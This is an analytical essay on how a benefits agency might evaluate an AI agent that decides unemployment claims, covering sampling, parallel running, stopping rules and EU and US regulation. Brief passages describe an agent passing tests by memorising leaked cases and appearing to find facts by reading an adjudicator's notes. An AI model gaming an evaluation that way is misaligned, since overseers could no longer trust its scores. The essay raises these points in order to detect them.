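The agent was right in 40 cases (20%) without the fact and 152 (76%) with it, a knowledge gap of 56 percentage points. In 116 cases it lacked only the fact, which the agency can write down for it. In 44 cases it was wrong both with and without the fact, so it needs better reasoning, another tool or permission to act, and more interviews with veterans won't help. In four cases it was right without the fact but wrong with it. The fact seems to have misled it, perhaps because the sentence stating it was badly worded.

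Adding a sentence about the alert tells the agent what the alert means, but also hints that it matters in this case. The agency can allow for this hint with a third run that adds a true but irrelevant sentence about the office. It should also try placing the useful sentence among the fifty others in a written skill, since that is where the agent would have to find it at work.

Agents can give different answers to the same case, so each version needs several runs. Kozachek and Srivastava found that individual models' results changed with the prompt's wording and even between repeats of the same test. The agency should also test the exact model and settings it intends to pay for. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, the cost of different agent systems can vary by orders of magnitude, so a supplier might demonstrate one that the agency can't afford to run on every claim.

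### Scoring questions and referrals as well as decisions

Grading only the final decision would miss much of what an adjudicator does. For example, the file in the machinist's claim doesn't show whether her colleagues took the same pay cut, and the agent could handle that gap well or badly in several ways.

| Response | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Makes none until the facts support one | Refuses the claim on the employer's word |
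| Deferral | Waits, and names her colleagues' pay as the missing fact | Waits without giving a reason |
| Question | Asks the employer who else took the cut, and when | Asks for "further information" |
| Referral | Sends conflicting accounts to an adjudicator | Leaves the claim in a queue that nobody checks |

The agency should report these scores separately and include the ordinary twins in each. An agent that refers every claim to a person would get a perfect score on the exceptions that need one, but its score on the twins would show how much unnecessary work it creates.

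Staff should take the same test. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that agencies design evaluations with the people who do the work, and that these evaluations allow comparison with the existing human system. If veterans get 90% of the exceptions right and recruits get 25%, an agent that gets 20% is a poor replacement for the veterans but not much worse than the recruits the office would otherwise hire. If the veterans get only 40%, the office has a problem whether or not it buys the agent.

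The agency should set its pass marks before it sees any results. Otherwise, managers who have already promised the savings will be tempted to decide that 20% is good enough.

### Changing a rule or breaking a data feed

The agency should also find out whether the agent notices when its knowledge goes out of date. It can make changes in a copy of its computer system without telling the agent. For example, it could:

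- swap a 1 and a 7 in one licence number out of every twenty, like the copying error in California;
- stop faxes from reaching the case files, as in Michigan;
- enter one employer's wages twice under different names, as in Robodebt;
- replace the guide's rule on pay cuts, but leave hundreds of decisions made under the old rule in the files the agent searches.

The score is the number of cases the agent decides before it reports a problem. If it handles 10,000 cases a day and 2% of them depend on a fax, it makes 200 decisions without the claimant's reply each day it fails to notice the problem. The test also needs some weeks in which nothing is wrong, to count false alarms.

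An agent that handles every claim in a fresh session could not notice that the faxes had stopped, however capable it was, because each missing fax would look like a case where the claimant didn't reply. An agency that discovers this gap should add a program that counts incoming faxes each day, which is much cheaper than a better agent.

This step has been tried the least. Kozachek and Srivastava kept their files unchanged during each run so that nothing outside the agent could explain what it did. An agency can keep most of that advantage by making one change at a time.

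### Why a random sample isn't enough

Suppose an agent decides 100,000 cases, of which 3% are exceptions. It is right on 99% of the ordinary cases and 20% of the exceptions.

- Errors on ordinary cases: 97,000 × 1% = 970
- Errors on exceptions: 3,000 × 80% = 2,400
- Overall accuracy: (100,000 − 3,370) ÷ 100,000 = 96.6%
- Share of errors that are exceptions: 2,400 ÷ 3,370 = 71%

A manager who saw only the overall accuracy of 96.6% might be pleased. If the agency taught the agent enough to get 76% of the exceptions right, as in the invented test results, 1,680 fewer people would get a wrong decision. But overall accuracy would rise only to 98.3%, an increase that would look trivial in a report to the minister.

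Checking a random sample of 500 cases wouldn't reveal much about the exceptions either, because it would contain only about 15 of them. If the agent got three of the 15 right, its true success rate on exceptions could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%. (All the ranges here use the usual 95% confidence level.)

An agent can also pass a random test perfectly and still make many errors. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is about 5% when *p* is 1%, so a 1% error rate remains plausible after a perfect result. At that rate, the agent would make 1,000 errors in 100,000 cases. If all of them were on exceptions, it would be wrong on a third of the exceptions.

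The agency could use stratified sampling, which means dividing the cases into groups and sampling each group separately. For example, it could check 250 ordinary cases and 250 exceptions. To estimate the agent's overall accuracy, it must then weight each group's result by that group's share of real cases. If 3% of real cases are exceptions, and the agent gets 99% of ordinary cases and 20% of exceptions right, its overall accuracy is 0.97 × 99% + 0.03 × 20% = 96.6%. Without the weights, the agency would get 59.5% and greatly underestimate the agent's accuracy.

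For a random sample of *n* cases, the variance of the estimated error rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For the stratified sample, the two groups' variances are multiplied by the squares of their shares and added:

0.97² × (0.01 × 0.99)/250 + 0.03² × (0.8 × 0.2)/250

| Sample of 500 | Exceptions checked | Plausible range for accuracy on exceptions | Margin on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 15 | 4% to 48% | ±1.6 points |
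| Stratified | 250 | 15% to 25% | ±1.2 points |

The stratified sample gives a much better estimate for the exceptions and a slightly better one for all cases together. The overall estimate improves because chance no longer determines how many exceptions are in the sample.

An agency can't list all its exceptions in advance. If it could, it could send them to staff. It has to choose test cases using warning signs that veterans suggest, such as returned letters, a recent change of employer or a wage that appears twice. Suppose these signs mark 10% of cases and catch 80% of the exceptions. A sample of 250 marked cases would then contain about 60 exceptions, and 250 unmarked cases would contain about two. Together, they would still contain about four times as many exceptions as the random sample, and the unmarked cases would give the agency a chance to discover exceptions that the veterans didn't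 think of.

The cases that veterans remember can't replace this sample. Veterans probably remember the strangest cases, so an agent's score on those doesn't show how often it would fail in a normal month.

### Parallel running

The next stage is parallel running, in which the agent processes the same live cases as staff, but only the staff's decisions take effect. Staff shouldn't see the agent's answers, or they may start to follow them.

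The agency must give the agent each file as it was on the day the claim arrived. If the agent gets the finished file, it can read the adjudicator's note of her call to the employer and appear to have found out for itself what the employer told her. Letting the agent contact employers and claimants would bother them a second time, so the agency can instead record the questions the agent would have asked and compare them with those staff asked. For a small sample, it could also send the agent's questions to see whether the answers are useful.

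Experts should then investigate the cases in which the agent and the staff reached different results, without assuming that the staff were right. Suppose the agent makes its 3,370 errors in 100,000 decisions to pay or refuse, and staff make 2,000, including 500 in the same cases. The experts would review 4,370 disagreements and find 2,870 errors by the agent and 1,500 by the staff. They would miss the 500 shared errors, which are among the 95,630 cases where the agent and the staff agreed. A random sample of 500 of those cases would include only about three of the shared errors, but even three might point to a common cause.

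A trial of a month or two is too short. If one kind of exception occurs once in 10,000 cases and the office handles 100,000 cases a year, a given month has a 43% chance of containing none. Some exceptions also depend on the calendar, as Johnson's did on weekends and bank holidays. Canada cancelled a pilot of Phoenix in one department, where a full pay year could have exposed many of the missing functions.

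### Learning from quality-control samples

American benefit programmes already recheck random samples of their own decisions. In food assistance, state reviewers investigate a sample of cases each month, usually interviewing the household and verifying its circumstances. Federal reviewers recheck some of their work. In unemployment insurance, investigators for the Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme contact claimants and employers again, and they examine refusals as well as payments.

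These samples are a better model for checking an agent than rereading its summary, because the reviewers gather the facts again. An agency could give its experts the original files and a telephone and have them decide a random selection of the agent's cases from scratch, without seeing its answers. But most states sample only about 480 unemployment payments a year. If 3% were exceptions, the sample would include only about 14 of them, so the agency would have to add marked cases.

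The food-assistance programme also shows the risk of tying money to the result. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle federal allegations that they had biased their samples to report fewer errors. The stakes are now higher because a state's error rate can determine how much of the cost of benefits it pays. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed* points out that the law lets states with particularly high error rates delay this cost by up to two years, while states with somewhat lower rates can't.

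States are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to find errors before they pay benefits, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union told Michigan Public that it was especially concerned about AI in decisions where the state has an incentive to deny benefits. An auditor outside the programme should therefore draw the sample and report wrongful refusals as prominently as overpayments.

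### Finding people who don't appeal

Few of the people MiDAS wrongly accused appealed, so an agency has to look for errors among people who don't appeal. Suppose it refuses 5,000 claims in a month and 350 people appeal. It could pick 200 of the other 4,650 at random and have an adjudicator contact them and reinvestigate. If 30 of those 200 refusals were wrong, the agency could estimate that it wrongly refused about 700 of the 4,650, with a plausible range of roughly 470 to 930.

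Some of the 200 won't answer, and the agency must not drop them from the calculation, because they may have moved and the move could also be why they were refused. If the agency found 30 errors among the 140 people it reached, and the facts for the other 60 remain unknown, the true number of errors in the sample could be anything from 30 to 90. Trying a new address or contacting an employer would narrow that range more cheaply than drawing a bigger sample.

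### When to stop, and who takes over

A stopping rule specifies in advance what test result will make the agency switch the agent off. For example, experts could re-decide 100 randomly chosen refusals each week, and the agency could stop all automatic refusals if six or more were wrong.

| True error rate in refusals | Chance of stopping in a given week |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 10% | 94% |

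If the agency considers a 2% error rate tolerable, this rule would needlessly stop an agent with that rate about once in 65 weeks. At a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one stop within four weeks is about 86%. The agency also needs a rule for single cases. One refusal caused by a broken fax feed is enough reason to stop the agent, because the same fault will affect other cases.

Someone whose career doesn't depend on the project should have the power to stop it, because noticing a fault doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Michigan's automatic fraud findings continued for 15 months after a judge blamed the system for one of them.

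An agency can stop the agent only if people can do its work. Suppose, for example, that an agency receives 10,000 cases a day and has kept 104 experienced staff, who can each decide 24 a day. If it switched the agent off completely, staff could decide about 2,500 cases a day and the backlog would grow by 7,500 a day. New recruits need about six months to be ready, and by then around 940,000 cases would be waiting.

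But if refusals make up 2,000 of the 10,000 cases, 84 people can take them over while the agent continues to approve claims. Suppliers should therefore build the agent so that the agency can switch off one type of decision without the others. The agency should try switching off one type for a week each year to find out whether staff still have the right passwords and permissions and remember how to decide a claim.

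### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets testing duties for "high-risk" systems, which include some that control access to essential public services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. An agent that decided who gets unemployment benefit would be one. The duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this type of system. A system that a public authority puts into service before then has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly. An agency that launches an agent in November 2027 could have over two and a half years longer to comply than one that launches in January 2028.

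The delay matters because Schmitz and colleagues found that German agencies generally had well-established oversight only where the law demanded it.

Article 9 of the amended AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to test a high-risk system before it enters service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A public authority that develops a system for its own use counts as the provider. The article doesn't require a separate threshold for exceptions, so an agency could set a single threshold of 95% overall accuracy and pass an agent that gets only 20% of exceptions right.

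The Act exempts a system from these duties if it performs only "a preparatory task" and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. An agency might argue that summarising evidence for an adjudicator is preparatory, but a fact the summary omits can decide the claim. The provider must document its reasons for claiming the exemption, which would be a good place for an auditor to start.

American federal agencies must already test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it for harm and train the people who work with it. The White House budget office, OMB, directed them to adopt these minimum risk practices in April 2025. Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the definition of "high-impact" AI, which covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

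Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and found that some had met the requirements, others had reclassified their systems or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying can be legitimate. In August, the government's personnel agency advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). But an AI system's ranking of applicants can influence who gets a job even if a person makes the offer.

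According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, the memorandum also allows exemptions for small, short pilots if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or obstruct critical operations. Agencies must disclose these waivers publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

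These rules bind federal agencies but not the states, which run unemployment insurance and food assistance and must follow the federal rules for each programme. The American Civil Liberties Union wants to know whether Michigan obtained the required federal approval before it started using its tool on food benefits.

### Cost, leaked cases and experts who disagree

The test takes a lot of staff time for a small office, but little compared with the work it protects. If three adjudicators and a lawyer each spend half an hour per case on 200 exceptions and 200 twins, they need 800 hours in total, which is two and a half days' work for an office with 40 adjudicators. Collecting the cases would take longer. Offices that apply the same law could share the cases that depend on it, but each would need its own cases for local workarounds.

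The rechecking after launch costs more because it continues for as long as the agent is in use. If an agency can't afford it, the savings from using the agent depend partly on leaving its mistakes undetected.

Test cases can also leak into a manual or a supplier's training data, and an agent may then pass by remembering the answers. The agency should keep some cases sealed, forbid the supplier to retain any of them and replace a share every year. It can look for a leak by comparing the agent's results on old cases with its results on new ones that need the same knowledge. If the agent gets 90% of the old cases right but only 60% of equally difficult new ones, it has probably memorised some answers. Privacy is another reason to control access. Kozachek and Srivastava warn that a test built from live records is as sensitive as the records themselves, so they invented their own files.

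Experts won't agree on every answer. Seven practitioners with doctorates rated the output of Kozachek and Srivastava's agents. When two of them rated how much substance the same run contained, their agreement was 0.36, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. For a question about system security, it was 0.12. The researchers therefore relied on facts they could check against the records, such as budget figures.

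An agency can do the same for most exceptions, because whether an alert stops payments is a matter of fact. It should keep the cases on which adjudicators disagree, such as whether a particular pay cut was "unreasonable", because without them the test would contain only easy questions. They can form a separate set, in which the agent should identify the disputed point and refer the claim to a person. If the lawyer can settle the point for good, the office should put the answer in its manual, where staff and the agent can use it.

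### Knowledge nobody thought to test

A test can only include the exceptions that somebody has thought of. An agency could estimate how many have been missed by using a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Two groups of veterans independently list the kinds of exception they know. Suppose one group lists 60 kinds, the other lists 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second group has found half of the first group's exceptions, so it has probably found about half of all exceptions. The estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. Together the groups listed 80, so about 20 are on neither list.

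The true number is probably higher. The calculation assumes that one group's chance of listing an exception doesn't depend on whether the other group listed it. But both groups will tend to remember the same dramatic cases and will forget steps they take without thinking.

The agency can also check the lists against the cases that experts re-decide after launch, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Suppose experts re-decide 250 marked and 250 unmarked cases and find 60 exceptions among the marked ones and two among the unmarked. Of these, 18 of the 60 and one of the two are of kinds that neither group had listed. Only 10% of all cases are marked, so each unmarked case in the sample represents nine times as many cases as a marked one. The lists therefore miss about (18 + 9) ÷ (60 + 18) = 35% of the exceptions that occur. This figure is rough because it depends heavily on the two exceptions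 found among unmarked cases. The agency can add the new kinds to the test and run it again, as long as it still employs people who can recognise them.
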